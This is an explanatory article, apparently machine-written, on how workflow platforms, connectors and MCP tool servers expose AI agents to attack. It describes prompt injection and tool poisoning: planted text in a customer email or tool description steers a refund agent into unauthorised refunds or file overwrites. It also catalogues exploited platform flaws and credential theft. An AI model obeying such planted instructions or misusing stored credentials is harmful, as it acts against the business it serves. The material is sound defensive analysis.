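# Workflow automation and integration platforms as an attack surface for AI agents

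## How AI agents act through automation platforms, connectors and tool servers

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls software tools to carry out a task. The model itself only produces text. To read a mailbox or refund a payment, an agent needs another program to turn that text into a request, attach a credential that the mail or payment service will accept, and send it. Workflow platforms, connectors, tool servers and gateways do this, and together they make up the middle layer. They have bugs like any other software, and companies ran many of them before agents came along. With agents, a language model that reads text from strangers now chooses which stored credential to use and for what.

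### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical shop uses a support agent, built from existing products, to handle refund requests. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent reads the email, looks up the order, refunds the payment and posts a note on the customer's record.

The shop built its agent on a workflow platform, software such as n8n or Langflow that chains triggers, model calls and actions, and usually stores the credentials they need. The platform handles the first step without a model. It checks the mailbox on a schedule, using a credential that an administrator stored months ago, and inserts the text of the new message into a prompt. It then sends the prompt to a model, often one that another company hosts, which also requires a stored credential.

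The model returns a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters, in this case the order lookup and an order number. Microsoft's *Agents*, the documentation for the workflow platform Azure Logic Apps Automation, explains that when the model chooses a tool, the platform's runtime calls it and feeds the result back to the model, repeating until the model gives a final answer or the loop hits its iteration limit. n8n's *AI Agent* describes the same division of labour, in which the agent "decides which tools to call to complete a task" and the tools make the calls.

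The order lookup goes to an MCP server, a tool server that offers functions to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard introduced in November 2024. The server has the password to the order database, runs the query and returns the order. For the refund, the platform uses its own connector to Stripe, a payment company. A connector links a platform to one outside service and consists of a stored credential and a set of actions. The Stripe connector takes the payment reference and the amount from the model's text, adds the shop's Stripe key and sends the request. The note goes through an integration platform, a hosted service that keeps users' account connections and makes calls on behalf of many apps or agents. It attaches the token for the customer-records service and posts the note.

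| Step | What decides | What holds the credential | What makes the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | A fixed trigger | Workflow platform | Workflow platform |
| Look up the order | The model | MCP server | MCP server |
| Refund the payment | The model, then perhaps a person | Workflow platform's Stripe connector | Workflow platform's Stripe connector |
| Post the note | The model | Integration platform | Integration platform |

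The model appears in only one column and the customer in none, although the customer's words shaped every decision after the first. In a conventional application, permission attaches to a logged-in user who asks for a particular thing. In an agent workflow, the party that asked, the program that chose the action, the program with the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies this separation as the root of the security problem.

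Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes one way to add the "perhaps a person" in the refund row. A hook in the refund agent's code pauses the run before it creates a refund and asks a human to approve. The hook fires whatever the model has concluded, so it is much more reliable than a prompt telling the model to ask first. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, that human approval before a tool call is the main defence against harmful agent actions and often the only one.

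### What the components are, and how they differ

"Automation platform", "connector" and "tool server" describe roles, and one product can fill several. According to n8n's *How tools work*, an n8n agent can use another workflow, custom code, a plain web request or an MCP server as a tool. Composio's *How to integrate Stripe MCP with Grok Build* presents Composio, an integration platform, as a remote MCP endpoint that can chain actions across several apps in one run. For security, the useful differences are who runs each component and whose credentials it holds.

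A workflow platform often runs on the company's own machines and holds the credentials for that company's automations, including ones unrelated to agents. An integration platform runs on its vendor's machines and holds connections for many customers at once, so each customer has less to maintain but can inspect much less. An MCP server can be a small program on somebody's laptop or a remote service, and it typically provides access to one system, such as a database.

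Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes two more parts, the host and the client. The host is the application in which the agent runs, here the workflow platform, and it contains one client for each server. A server receives only the context it needs. The full conversation stays with the host, and servers cannot see into one another. This isolates the connections but does little to isolate the content, because the host gives the results from all the servers to the same model. Text returned by one server can therefore influence a call to another. For this reason, Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the guide to the company's own MCP server, warns users to take care when they combine it with other servers.

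A gateway is a proxy that agents' calls to models or tools pass through, and it often holds the keys those calls need. PolicyLayer, a gateway vendor, lets a customer write a rule for the refund tool (allow, deny, limit the rate or require approval) and applies it to each call before the call reaches Stripe. The shop can then enforce policy in one place, but an attacker also has a single target that all the calls pass through.

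Logs are split up in the same way as the credentials. Microsoft's platform logs every tool call with its arguments, inputs and outputs when the agent loop runs inside the workflow. When the loop runs in Microsoft's separate agent service, the workflow log shows a single call and the final output.

### Keys, tokens and scopes

An API key is a string that a service gives an account holder and that a program sends with each request. The service checks the string but, by default, does not check who sent it. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, any person, agent or system with a standard secret key can do anything in the account, including issuing refunds, reading customer data and triggering payouts. A restricted key allows only the access its owner selected for each type of resource, which can be none, read or write (write includes read). The refund connector needs very few of these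 permissions. If the administrator pasted in the full secret key instead, refunds would still work, and the mistake would not show in daily use.

Stripe has been pushing its customers to give autonomous agents restricted keys that are tagged for agent use. Stripe's *API keys* explains that these tagged keys automatically come under the account's approval rules. The company gave users of its MCP server until 30 November 2026 to replace full-access keys and untagged restricted keys, which the server refuses from December.

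OAuth lets an administrator connect a service without handing over a key. The administrator clicks "connect", signs in on the service's own login page and approves access. The service then issues the platform an OAuth token, a credential that lets an app act for a user within stated permissions. These permissions are the token's scope, which might allow reading mail but not sending it. Many integration products support both keys and OAuth. Workato's *Stripe Billing Operations*, for example, lets a user create the same Stripe connection by pasting a key or by logging in and approving access.

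The access token sent with each request usually expires quickly. A refresh token lets the platform get new access tokens without asking the user again, which makes it more useful to an attacker than an access token. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects agents to make refresh tokens more important, since agents can keep working across several systems long after the user's first interaction. Sessions on Stripe's MCP server end 14 days after the original approval, however often the client refreshes, and a person then has to log in again.

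MCP has its own rules for tokens, although Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. When a remote server uses it, the checks are split between two servers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that looks after MCP, the authorization server establishes who is asking and what that user granted, while the MCP server establishes whether the token is valid there and whether local policy allows the call. The MCP server must also reject tokens issued for any other recipient, and must not pass on the tokens it receives. The order server therefore cannot forward the platform's token to the database and needs its own credential, which is another secret to store. A server that runs as a local process takes its credentials from its environment, the settings it receives from the machine it runs on.

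A token's scopes tend to grow over a long-running job. When a client lacks a permission, the server lists the missing scopes, and the specification advises the client to request a new token covering those plus everything it had requested before. This keeps users from losing permissions midway through a task.

Even a perfectly narrow scope restricts only the kinds of action an agent can take, however carefully it is configured. Permission to create refunds lets the agent refund the broken lamp, but it also lets the agent issue a refund the shop does not owe.

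### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose the email about the lamp also tells the agent to refund somebody else's larger order. Prompt injection is text that makes an agent reading it follow someone else's instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this form indirect because the attacker has no access to the agent and only plants text where the agent will find it. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's name, description or output. It can work even if the agent never uses the tool, because the model reads the descriptions of all available tools to choose among them.

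The attacker in this example has no permission to order refunds, but gets a connector that does have permission to order them. This is called a confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers gave a compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

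Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have helped much, because there were other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write in that directory. The engineers added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. Users could then give the compiler only references they already held.

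A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it. The problem also occurs in the middle layer when no language model is involved. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* opens its list of attacks with a confused-deputy problem in MCP servers that act as proxies. Agents make the problem worse in one respect, because someone who emails the support agent can influence both which tool the model picks and what input the tool receives. Hardy's user could supply only a file name, and the compiler's code determined everything else.

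Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, whereas most research has treated it as a weakness of models. They want each tool call to be checked for both whose authority the agent is using and where the content that prompted the call came from. That seems right as far as it goes, but the source of the content is hard to use as a test in the refund case, because the untrusted email is also the only reason to refund anything. A rule that blocked every action influenced by untrusted text would prevent the agent from doing its job. The check has to compare the proposed refund with something the customer did not write, such as the order record or a limit on the amount.

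### Blast radius

Blast radius is everything an attacker can read or do, and for how long, after compromising a given component. Security writers often use the term loosely. A precise description names the component assumed to be compromised, the credentials the attacker can then read or cause the system to use, the actions each credential permits, and how long the access lasts. The choice of component matters most because changing it changes the other three, as the shop's case shows.

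In the first case, the attacker has steered the agent through an email and controls nothing else. The attacker can't read any credentials because the model never sees them. The system will still use three of them on the attacker's behalf, but only through the agent's tools for order lookups, refunds and notes. The attacker can't make payouts, even if the Stripe key would allow them, because the agent has no tool for that. Any approval step or cap on refunds still applies. The access lasts for one run unless the planted text enters the agent's memory or the attacker sends another email.

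n8n's *Set a custom encryption key* explains that the workflow platform encrypts credentials before saving them to its database, using a key that it generates on first launch and keeps in its settings folder. Someone who takes over the machine can usually reach both the key and the database. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, points out that these are enough to decrypt every stored credential offline. n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* describes how newer versions encrypt the data with a replaceable key, which is stored in the database and protected by a master key that never changes, so an intruder with the master key and the database can still decrypt everything.

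So the attacker now reads the mailbox token, the Stripe key, the model provider key, and whatever the marketing and finance teams stored on the same platform. The agent's tool list no longer limits the attacker, who can call Stripe directly and do anything the key permits. Direct calls also bypass any approval step built into the workflow, but Stripe's own approval rules for agent-tagged keys still apply because Stripe enforces them. The order database's password and the customer-records token are stored elsewhere, so the attacker can use them only through the order server and the integration platform. Repairing the platform does not end the access, because a copied key works until it expires or the shop revokes it. Stripe (2026) therefore recommends expiry dates, scheduled rotation and lists of permitted network addresses.

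If the shop moves its secrets into a vault, a separate system that stores secrets and releases or uses them under its own access rules, the platform's database no longer contains the Stripe key. An intruder on the running platform can still request whatever the platform is allowed to request from the vault, and the vault's design determines how much the intruder gets. The vault is also a third component that an attacker could take over. If it serves the website, the payroll system and the backups as well, an attacker who takes it over gets all of their secrets and can use each one until staff replace it. A vault that served only this platform would have about the same blast radius as the platform had before.

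How much external secret storage limits the damage therefore depends on the attack. It may help a lot if an attacker steals a copy of the platform's database, but it does very little if the attacker steers an agent, because the agent never needed to read the key.

### How people catalogue flaws, and what the evidence can show

A disclosed flaw in a product normally receives a unique identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. CVE-2026-25053, for example, is a flaw in n8n's Git node, the component that works with code repositories. It lets a user with permission to create or edit workflows run commands or read files on the host machine, so an attacker first needs an account or a stolen credential. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.10 and 2.5.0.

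Most entries also carry a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score from 0 to 10. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". Vendors usually publish the base score, which describes the flaw in general. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* notes that an environmental score accounts for local conditions and that each organisation has to calculate it for itself.

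This gap is unusually wide for the middle layer. Two companies may run the same vulnerable version of n8n. One keeps it on a private network, with a single trusted administrator and a stored key to a weather service. The other exposes it to the internet, lets fifty people edit workflows, and stores the refund key and an administrator's cloud credentials in it. The published score is the same for both, and it doesn't show whether an installation has the affected component switched on, who can log in, or what the stored credentials give access to.

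The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive to federal agencies, contrasts it with the National Vulnerability Database, which lists every publicly known flaw with a CVE number. A flaw's listing in CISA's catalogue is strong evidence of real attacks, but its absence is weak evidence of safety, because somebody has to notice an attack and report it. Many weaknesses never enter either catalogue. A guessable encryption key or an access token that an employee published by accident has no CVE number, because the fault is in one installation and not in the product. Prompt injection is also a poor fit for CVE numbering, because vendors have assigned numbers to particular cases but no patch stops models in general from following planted text.

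Advisories prove that certain versions had a flaw, but they don't show how many people ran those versions in a dangerous way. Internet scans provide some evidence of this by counting the servers that can be reached from outside, sometimes with their version numbers. Scans that stay within the law seldom reveal which credentials a server holds, and some of the servers counted may be decoys.

Experiments on agents measure susceptibility as the share of trials in which a particular model with particular tools followed planted instructions. That share applies only to the set-up tested and can become outdated quickly as models change. It also does not estimate how often attackers try. Only incident reports show that harm took place, and they are biased because the affected company usually decides what to publish and investigators may have to reconstruct the cause from incomplete logs.

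## Published flaws in workflow and integration platforms

Between December 2025 and July 2026, n8n disclosed six flaws that each let a logged-in user break out of the same component and run programs on the underlying machine. Advisories for other parts of the product appeared during the same period. Meanwhile, attackers exploited flaws in two other workflow platforms, Langflow and Node-RED, that didn't require an account. Most of these bugs are of kinds programmers have known about for decades, but they affect machines that store credentials for many other services.

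### n8n's expression engine

An expression in n8n is a small piece of JavaScript that a user types into a settings field. In the shop's refund workflow, an expression might convert the lamp's price from the order record into cents for Stripe. No vendor can supply every calculation in advance, so n8n has to run code written by its users on a system that also holds credentials. It runs this code in a sandbox, a restricted environment where code can compute values but should not reach anything else. Code that escapes the sandbox has n8n's own privileges, and n8n can decrypt every credential in its database because its workflows need them.

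According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), CVE-2025-68613 allowed a logged-in user to execute any code with n8n's privileges, because expressions the user supplied could run with too little isolation from the underlying runtime. The flaw became public on 19 December 2025. It dated back to version 0.211.0, and n8n fixed it in versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0. Those who could not upgrade at once were advised to let only fully trusted people edit workflows and to run n8n with few operating-system and network privileges, though neither measure removes the risk entirely.

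The December fix was incomplete. GCVE's *GHSA-5XRP-6693-JJX9* (2026), a database entry of 27 January, describes unsafe expression evaluation in almost the same words used for the December flaw. Its description matches CVE-2026-1470, which AhnLab's *N8n Security Update Advisory* classes as a sandbox bypass leading to remote code execution. CVE-2026-25049 followed eight days later. n8n's *Security Advisory* on that flaw explains that people had found "additional exploits" in expression evaluation after the December fix, and that anyone with permission to create or modify workflows could run system commands on the host. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw 9.4 in *CVE-2026-25049* (2026). CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026) warned two days after publication that the damage could extend to connected systems.

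Another escape, CVE-2026-27577, followed on 25 February, and two more on 22 July. GitLab's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026) describes a way around the filter that screens expressions for dangerous constructs, and GitLab's *GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m* (2026) describes an escape through a different JavaScript feature.

A filter of this sort has to recognise every route from a harmless-looking expression to the runtime. JavaScript has many such routes, and an attacker needs only one that the filter misses. n8n seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In a post on its disclosure policy, it wrote that it was investing in changes to expression evaluation that would remove whole classes of flaws, so that it would not have to patch them one at a time. But one of the two July flaws, CVE-2026-65591, was in what GitLab calls the legacy engine, which was still the default setting in the affected versions.

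n8n also runs user-written code outside expressions. On 25 February it disclosed seven flaws, including sandbox escapes in the components that run users' JavaScript and Python, and remote code execution through the Merge node, which combines data from several sources. One month later n8n fixed the Merge node again. The node's SQL mode lets users write database-style queries, and the sandbox around the query library failed to stop some queries from reading files on the host and running code.

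n8n rejects the reading that its product has a security problem. Its argument is that the code has been public for years, that far more people are now examining it, and that well-secured projects such as Linux and Chromium also have very long lists of CVEs. As an argument about the number of advisories, this is fair. It is a weaker answer to six escapes from one sandbox, five of them disclosed after n8n knew that researchers were working on it.

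The table lists the main n8n flaws. All of them except Ni8mare require an account.

| Flaw | Class | Access needed | Consequence | Fixed in | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | Expression sandbox escape | Can edit workflows | Code execution on the host | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 | 19 Dec 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21858 (Ni8mare) | Improper input validation | None, if a suitable form is live | Reading files on the host, sometimes more | 1.121.0 (18 Nov 2025) | 7 Jan 2026 |
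| CVE-2026-21877 | Unsafe file writing | Any account | Code execution | 1.121.3 (Nov 2025) | Jan 2026 |
| CVE-2026-1470 | Expression sandbox escape | Can edit workflows | Code execution on the host | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 | 27 Jan 2026 |
| CVE-2026-25049 | Expression sandbox escape | Can edit workflows | Commands on the host | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.2 | 4 Feb 2026 |
| CVE-2026-27577 | Expression sandbox escape | Can edit workflows | Commands on the host | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 | 25 Feb 2026 |
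| CVE-2026-33660 | Query sandbox escape in the Merge node | Can edit workflows | Reading files, code execution | 1.123.27, 2.13.3, 2.14.1 | 25 Mar 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33696 | Prototype pollution | Can edit workflows | Code execution | 1.123.27, 2.13.3, 2.14.1 | 25 Mar 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33663 | Missing ownership checks | Ordinary member, Community Edition | Theft of other users' credentials | 1.123.27, 2.13.3, 2.14.1 | 25 Mar 2026 |
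| CVE-2026-65591 | Expression filter bypass | Can edit workflows | Code execution on the host | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 | 22 July 2026 |

Scores for these flaws differ from page to page, partly because two versions of CVSS are in use. OSV's *GHSA-vpcf-gvg4-6qwr* (2026) gives the February expression escape 9.9 under version 3.1 and 9.4 under version 4.0, which n8n has adopted as its primary score. The same bulletin covers CVE-2026-27493, a web form flaw that attackers can exploit without an account. OSV's *GHSA-75g8-rv7v-32f7* (2026) gives it 9.0 under version 3.1 and 9.5 under version 4.0, so which of the two flaws ranks higher depends on the version used. n8n's bulletin labelled the expression escape critical and the form flaw only high. MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025), the official CVE record for CVE-2025-68613, lists that flaw at the maximum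 score of 10.

The form flaw also shows how scoring each entry alone can understate the risk. It let someone without an account submit text that n8n would then evaluate as an expression. Combined with any of the expression escapes, which supposedly required an account, it could give that person control of the machine.

### Who counts as a logged-in user

Requiring authentication limits a flaw less in n8n than in software with one trusted user, because n8n is designed to let many people automate their own work. If the shop's marketing assistant can edit workflows, each sandbox escape gives the Stripe key and the finance team's credentials to the assistant and to anyone who has phished the assistant's password. Waiting until the next maintenance window to patch such a flaw might be sensible in an installation with one trusted user, but it is riskier when many people can edit workflows. The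 recommended workaround, restricting editing to a few trusted people, removes much of the reason for buying the platform.

Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* (2026), from a company that sells security for AI agents, examines seven flaws that n8n disclosed on 25 March 2026. An account with the member role, which n8n assigns to every registered user by default, could exploit both critical flaws. One was the Merge node flaw, and the other, CVE-2026-33696, was prototype pollution. Most JavaScript objects inherit properties from a shared template, so a user who can write to that template can change how objects behave throughout the program. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN345* (2026), which reproduces n8n's advisories, scores both critical flaws 9.4. n8n suggested disabling the XML node as a stopgap for CVE-2026-33696, but Geordie AI points out that this is only a partial fix because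 a node for administering Google accounts had the same weakness.

CVE-2026-33663 let an ordinary member of n8n's free Community Edition steal other users' credentials without breaking out of a sandbox. The software could look up a stored credential by name without checking who owned it. A second check should have stopped the workflow before it ran, but it skipped generic web credentials such as passwords and header keys. The member's workflow could therefore decrypt a colleague's secret and return it in plain text. Credentials for n8n's built-in connectors, such as those for Slack or OpenAI, were not affected, and neither was the Enterprise Edition, which has further permission checks. n8n rated the flaw's severity at 8.5 and advised administrators to replace any generic credentials that might have leaked.

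The other flaws in the March group were more varied. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026) describes an SQL injection flaw in the node that reads data tables. On installations that used PostgreSQL, a user who could edit workflows could modify or delete data as well as read it. A flaw in account linking let some users who logged in through a company directory permanently take over an administrator's account. Another let one user's code read leftover memory that might contain secrets from someone else's run, and one more affected n8n's link to external vaults. The agency also reminded organisations that a patch does not undo an earlier intrusion, so any stored keys need replacing too.

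An agent can also be a logged-in user. Some companies let agents create and run workflows through n8n's programming interface. Geordie AI argues that a harmful workflow from such an agent would arrive as a normal, authenticated request that network monitoring could not distinguish from legitimate work. The company reported no case of this and sells a product to address the risk, but its reasoning seems sound. If planted text can steer an agent that has permission to edit workflows, an attacker does not need an account to exploit a flaw that requires a logged-in user.

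n8n has since fixed a flaw that comes close to this scenario. According to NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages, n8n's built-in AI assistant helped users set up credentials and could test them against a web address. It did not check that the address belonged to the service in question. Content that the assistant had fetched could influence the address, and a request carrying the user's credential could then go to someone else's server. The user had to bring the fetched content into the set-up process first, which helps explain the moderate score of 5.9. Versions 2.37.7 and 2.38.2 contain the fix, which is an ordinary check on an address and does not depend on the model recognising a trick.

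A separate group of n8n advisories included a flaw that let one user reuse another user's API key, and two flaws in n8n's support for MCP connections. None had a CVE number when heise's *n8n* reported on them, so a company that tracked its exposure only by CVE number would have missed them all. n8n fixed the flaws in versions 1.123.33 and 2.17.5, among others.

### The dispute over Ni8mare

CVE-2026-21858, which has a severity score of 10.0, became the best-known n8n flaw because attackers could exploit it without logging in. Cyera, the security company that found it, called it Ni8mare. n8n can publish web forms that start a workflow when somebody fills them in, and versions 1.65 to 1.120.4 did not properly validate input to certain forms. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) explains that an attacker could read arbitrary files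 on the server and, in some cases, then run code.

n8n's own account was much calmer. n8n (2026) told customers that a server was potentially vulnerable only if it had an active workflow that both began with a form and ended by returning a file. Such a workflow could "theoretically" give an attacker read access under limited conditions. Horizon3.ai, a company that tests networks by attacking them, likewise judged the practical reach of the flaw to be small. Others replied that an attacker could combine it with a second flaw and take over the whole server.

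Both positions can be right, because one is about how many servers were open to attack and the other is about what an attack would do to them. The second flaw left the number of servers with a suitable form unchanged, but it meant that the login requirement could no longer be relied on, because files on the server can contain what an attacker needs to pass as a legitimate user. CVE-2025-68613 was an obvious flaw to combine with it, and every release from 1.65 up to, but not including, 1.120.4 had both. Even on its own, the ability to read files was serious, because n8n's encryption key is in a file and, in a default installation, so is its database.

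The number of suitable forms is uncertain because a scan can often show which version a server runs, but not how its owner built each workflow. n8n itself initially defined the vulnerable forms too narrowly. An update to its *Security Advisory* on the n8n community forum states that forms without a file-upload field were also vulnerable. n8n also changed the workflow it had provided for finding affected forms, so administrators who had got an all-clear from the first version had to check again. Horizon3.ai's judgement is still plausible for n8n servers as a whole, but it would be little use to a company with a live public form, which strangers are meant to fill in.

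The notice recommended upgrading to version 1.121.0 or later. Version 1.121.0 fixed Ni8mare but still contained CVE-2025-68613, which n8n fixed in 1.121.1, and CVE-2026-21877, which it fixed in 1.121.3. CVE-2026-21877 let a logged-in user run code by writing files that n8n should have refused, and it affected both n8n's cloud service and customers' servers.

n8n had released the Ni8mare fix on 18 November 2025 and published the advisory on 7 January 2026, 50 days later. Its stated reasons were to let customers update at their own pace and to avoid setting off widespread attacks before they had done so. Once the advisory was out, attackers had very little work left to do, because Cyera's technical write-up and a working exploit from another researcher, Valentin Lobstein, appeared the same day.

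The delay fits badly with the policy n8n later described. The company argues that attackers can work out a flaw within hours from a visible fix in public source code. It now says that it keeps important fixes private until release day, publishes the patch and the advisory together, and gives customers at least 48 hours' notice of an update. By that reasoning, attackers could have worked out the Ni8mare flaw during the seven weeks its fix was public, while most customers had no reason to hurry to update. Geordie AI's list of affected versions shows that 1.121.0 also contained the fix for the directory-login takeover, which n8n did not disclose until 25 March.

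### Flaws that attackers have used

CISA added CVE-2025-68613 to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 11 March 2026, twelve weeks after disclosure, and gave federal agencies two weeks to act. The NVD entry links to a February report from Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, on Zerobot, malware that targets n8n. Attackers therefore exploited the flaw even though it requires a login. Geordie AI found none of the seven March flaws in the catalogue, but it checked only two days after their disclosure, too early to show whether attackers exploited them later.

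People use Langflow to assemble agents and other model-based applications in a visual editor. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in August CISA listed CVE-2026-9198, a code injection flaw in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 of the open-source edition, as actively exploited. An attacker without an account can use the flaw to run code on the server.

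At the end of the same month, attackers turned to CVE-2026-0768, another Langflow flaw that requires no login. Langflow did not validate input properly, so an attacker could run Python code as root, the account with full control of the machine. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8. VulnCheck, a security company that runs deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, saw more than 50 attempts within a few hours on 30 August and 360 by the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026).

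The attackers searched the server's settings for the Langflow administrator's login, OpenAI keys and Amazon cloud keys. They also read the file containing Langflow's own secret key, which protects the credentials stored in the platform, and checked whether the server offered remote logins to other machines. VulnCheck described this as a mix of reconnaissance and credential harvesting. The searches for OpenAI keys and the platform's secret key suggest that the attackers wanted more than free computing power.

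Some attackers did want computing power. On one of VulnCheck's decoys, an intruder used an older Langflow flaw to add the machine to a cryptocurrency-mining network, switched off its audit log, and scanned for more targets. Another intruder used a different flaw to install remote-access software for returning later, along with a program that collects credentials. VulnCheck counted more than 15,000 successful attempts against three Langflow flaws. These figures measure how hard attackers are trying but don't show how many real companies lost keys. The August traffic came mostly from Russia and reached only decoys in the UK, so it may have been the work of very few people.

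The Node-RED attacks were even simpler. Node-RED is a workflow platform for connecting devices and online services, and its browser-based editor lets users add steps that run system commands. Anyone who can open the editor can therefore run commands, and if the owner has not set up a login, that includes anyone who can reach the server. The attacker doesn't have to escape a sandbox, because running commands is a normal feature of the product.

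Knake (2026), in *After Supermarket Freezers, Factories Next?*, reports that the attacks began on 30 October 2026 and stresses that the cause is missing authentication, not a bug in Node-RED's code. Markovic (2026), in *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw*, reports that the intruders installed a Linux bot, which lets them send commands to the machine, and webshells, small programs that let them return. Arghire (2026), in *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks*, traces several attacks to the same internet address, so the early activity may have come from a single group. By 19 November, Japan's national response team, JPCERT/CC, was warning that attackers were also targeting systems in Japan, according to 日本時事新聞's *認証なしのNode-REDに不正な処理を登録する攻撃 国内でも標的に JPCERT/CCが注意喚起* (2026).

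The CVE number does not identify everyone at risk. Intruder's *CVE-2026-58115* (2026) shows that it covers four variants of the Siemens IoT2050, a small industrial computer whose software included Node-RED with no login on its interface. Siemens scored the flaw 10.0 and fixed it in V4.3.4.1 of the device's operating system. An operator who runs Node-RED without a login on another machine is just as exposed, but could look up the number, see only Siemens hardware and conclude that there was nothing to do. That operator has no patch to install, so the remedy is to turn on Node-RED's login and take the editor off the public internet.

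### Connections that leak between apps

Integration platforms manage OAuth logins for many services at once, which creates a risk separate from that of running users' code. After a user approves a connection, the service sends the user's browser back to the platform with a short-lived code, which the platform exchanges for a token. The platform has to know which app the code belongs to, and this is easy to get wrong when all the apps share one return address. A mistake is dangerous when outside developers can add apps to the platform's marketplace, because a developer may be hostile.

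In *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (USENIX Security 2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues tested how well platforms keep these logins separate. They built a semi-automated tool that examines a platform without access to its source code, and applied it to 18 popular platforms for workflow automation, virtual assistants and smart homes. Eleven were vulnerable to what the researchers call cross-app account takeover. When a user connects a malicious app, the platform confuses its login with a legitimate app's, and the attacker gains access to the user's account on the legitimate app. Another five were vulnerable to a related forgery, in which the attacker tricks the platform into making a connection the user never intended, which might send the user's data to an account the attacker controls.

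Sixteen of the 18 therefore failed in one way or the other, including products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Depending on the platform, the victim had to connect the hostile app or just click a prepared link. Because the fault was in the platform's shared login process, the attacker could reach accounts at services whose own security was sound. The sample mixes several kinds of product, so the proportion is not a failure rate for workflow platforms alone. The study tested for weaknesses and did not examine whether anyone had exploited them.

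The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors and worked with them on fixes. The underlying remedy is to bind each login to the app that started it. Microsoft, for example, gave each custom connector on Power Platform its own return address. The platform's vendor has to make this repair. A customer can upgrade n8n, or at least check which version is running, but has no comparable way to inspect how a hosted platform distinguishes one app's login from another's.

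## Published flaws in MCP servers and the software around them

Most of the n8n flaws required someone to edit a workflow, but an attacker without an account may be able to reach a bug in an MCP server by planting text for the agent to read. The bug can be of a long-known type, such as an unchecked file path. Researchers have found similar bugs in the helper programs that connect clients to servers, and in the systems of a company that hosts servers for others.

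### Anthropic's reference Git server

Anthropic, which created MCP, maintains mcp-server-git as an official example of how to write a server. The server lets an agent work with Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code. The owner can name one repository when starting the server, and would reasonably expect the agent to stay inside that repository.

*How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by Cyata, a company that sells controls for AI agents, describes three flaws. The server didn't check the path in a request against the configured repository, so an agent could work on any repository the server could reach. The tool for creating repositories accepted any directory, which exposed private files outside any repository to the model. The server also passed some of the model's text straight to the Git program, which could read it as a command option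 and overwrite a file.

None of the three flaws was enough to run programs on the machine. Cyata did so by combining the Git server with a tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's own Filesystem server or the editing functions built into AI coding tools. Most set-ups had one of these at the time. An attacker without access to the developer's computer could do the same by putting instructions in text that the agent would read, such as the description file of a public project, if the model followed them.

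INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) scores the file-overwriting flaw at 6.3 (medium). The Git server's flaws, like n8n's form flaw, are more serious when combined than a single score suggests.

The fixes are ordinary input checks. The server now rejects values that look like command options and confirms that the rest refer to something in the repository. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), it also resolves any links in the requested path before comparing it with the permitted one.

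Cyata's first report, sent on 24 June 2025, showed that the server did not enforce its own restriction, but it was marked "informative" the next day. Anthropic reopened the case after a second report demonstrated file overwriting and code execution, accepted it in September and committed a fix on 17 December.

GitLab's *GHSA-8g7g-hmwm-6rv2* (2026) describes a related fault in n8n-mcp, a server that lets agents manage n8n. The server built URLs from identifiers it had not checked. An authenticated caller could therefore use the stored n8n API key, without needing to see it, to send requests to other parts of the same n8n installation, including functions the administrator had disabled for agents. Disabling tools in the server works only if the server's code is correct, whereas n8n itself would have enforced any limits on the key.

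### mcp-remote and MCP Inspector

A server can also attack the client that connects to it. Many early MCP applications could connect only to servers on the same machine, so many people used mcp-remote, a proxy that passes an application's messages to a remote server. When a remote server requires a login, it sends the client the login page's address, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser.

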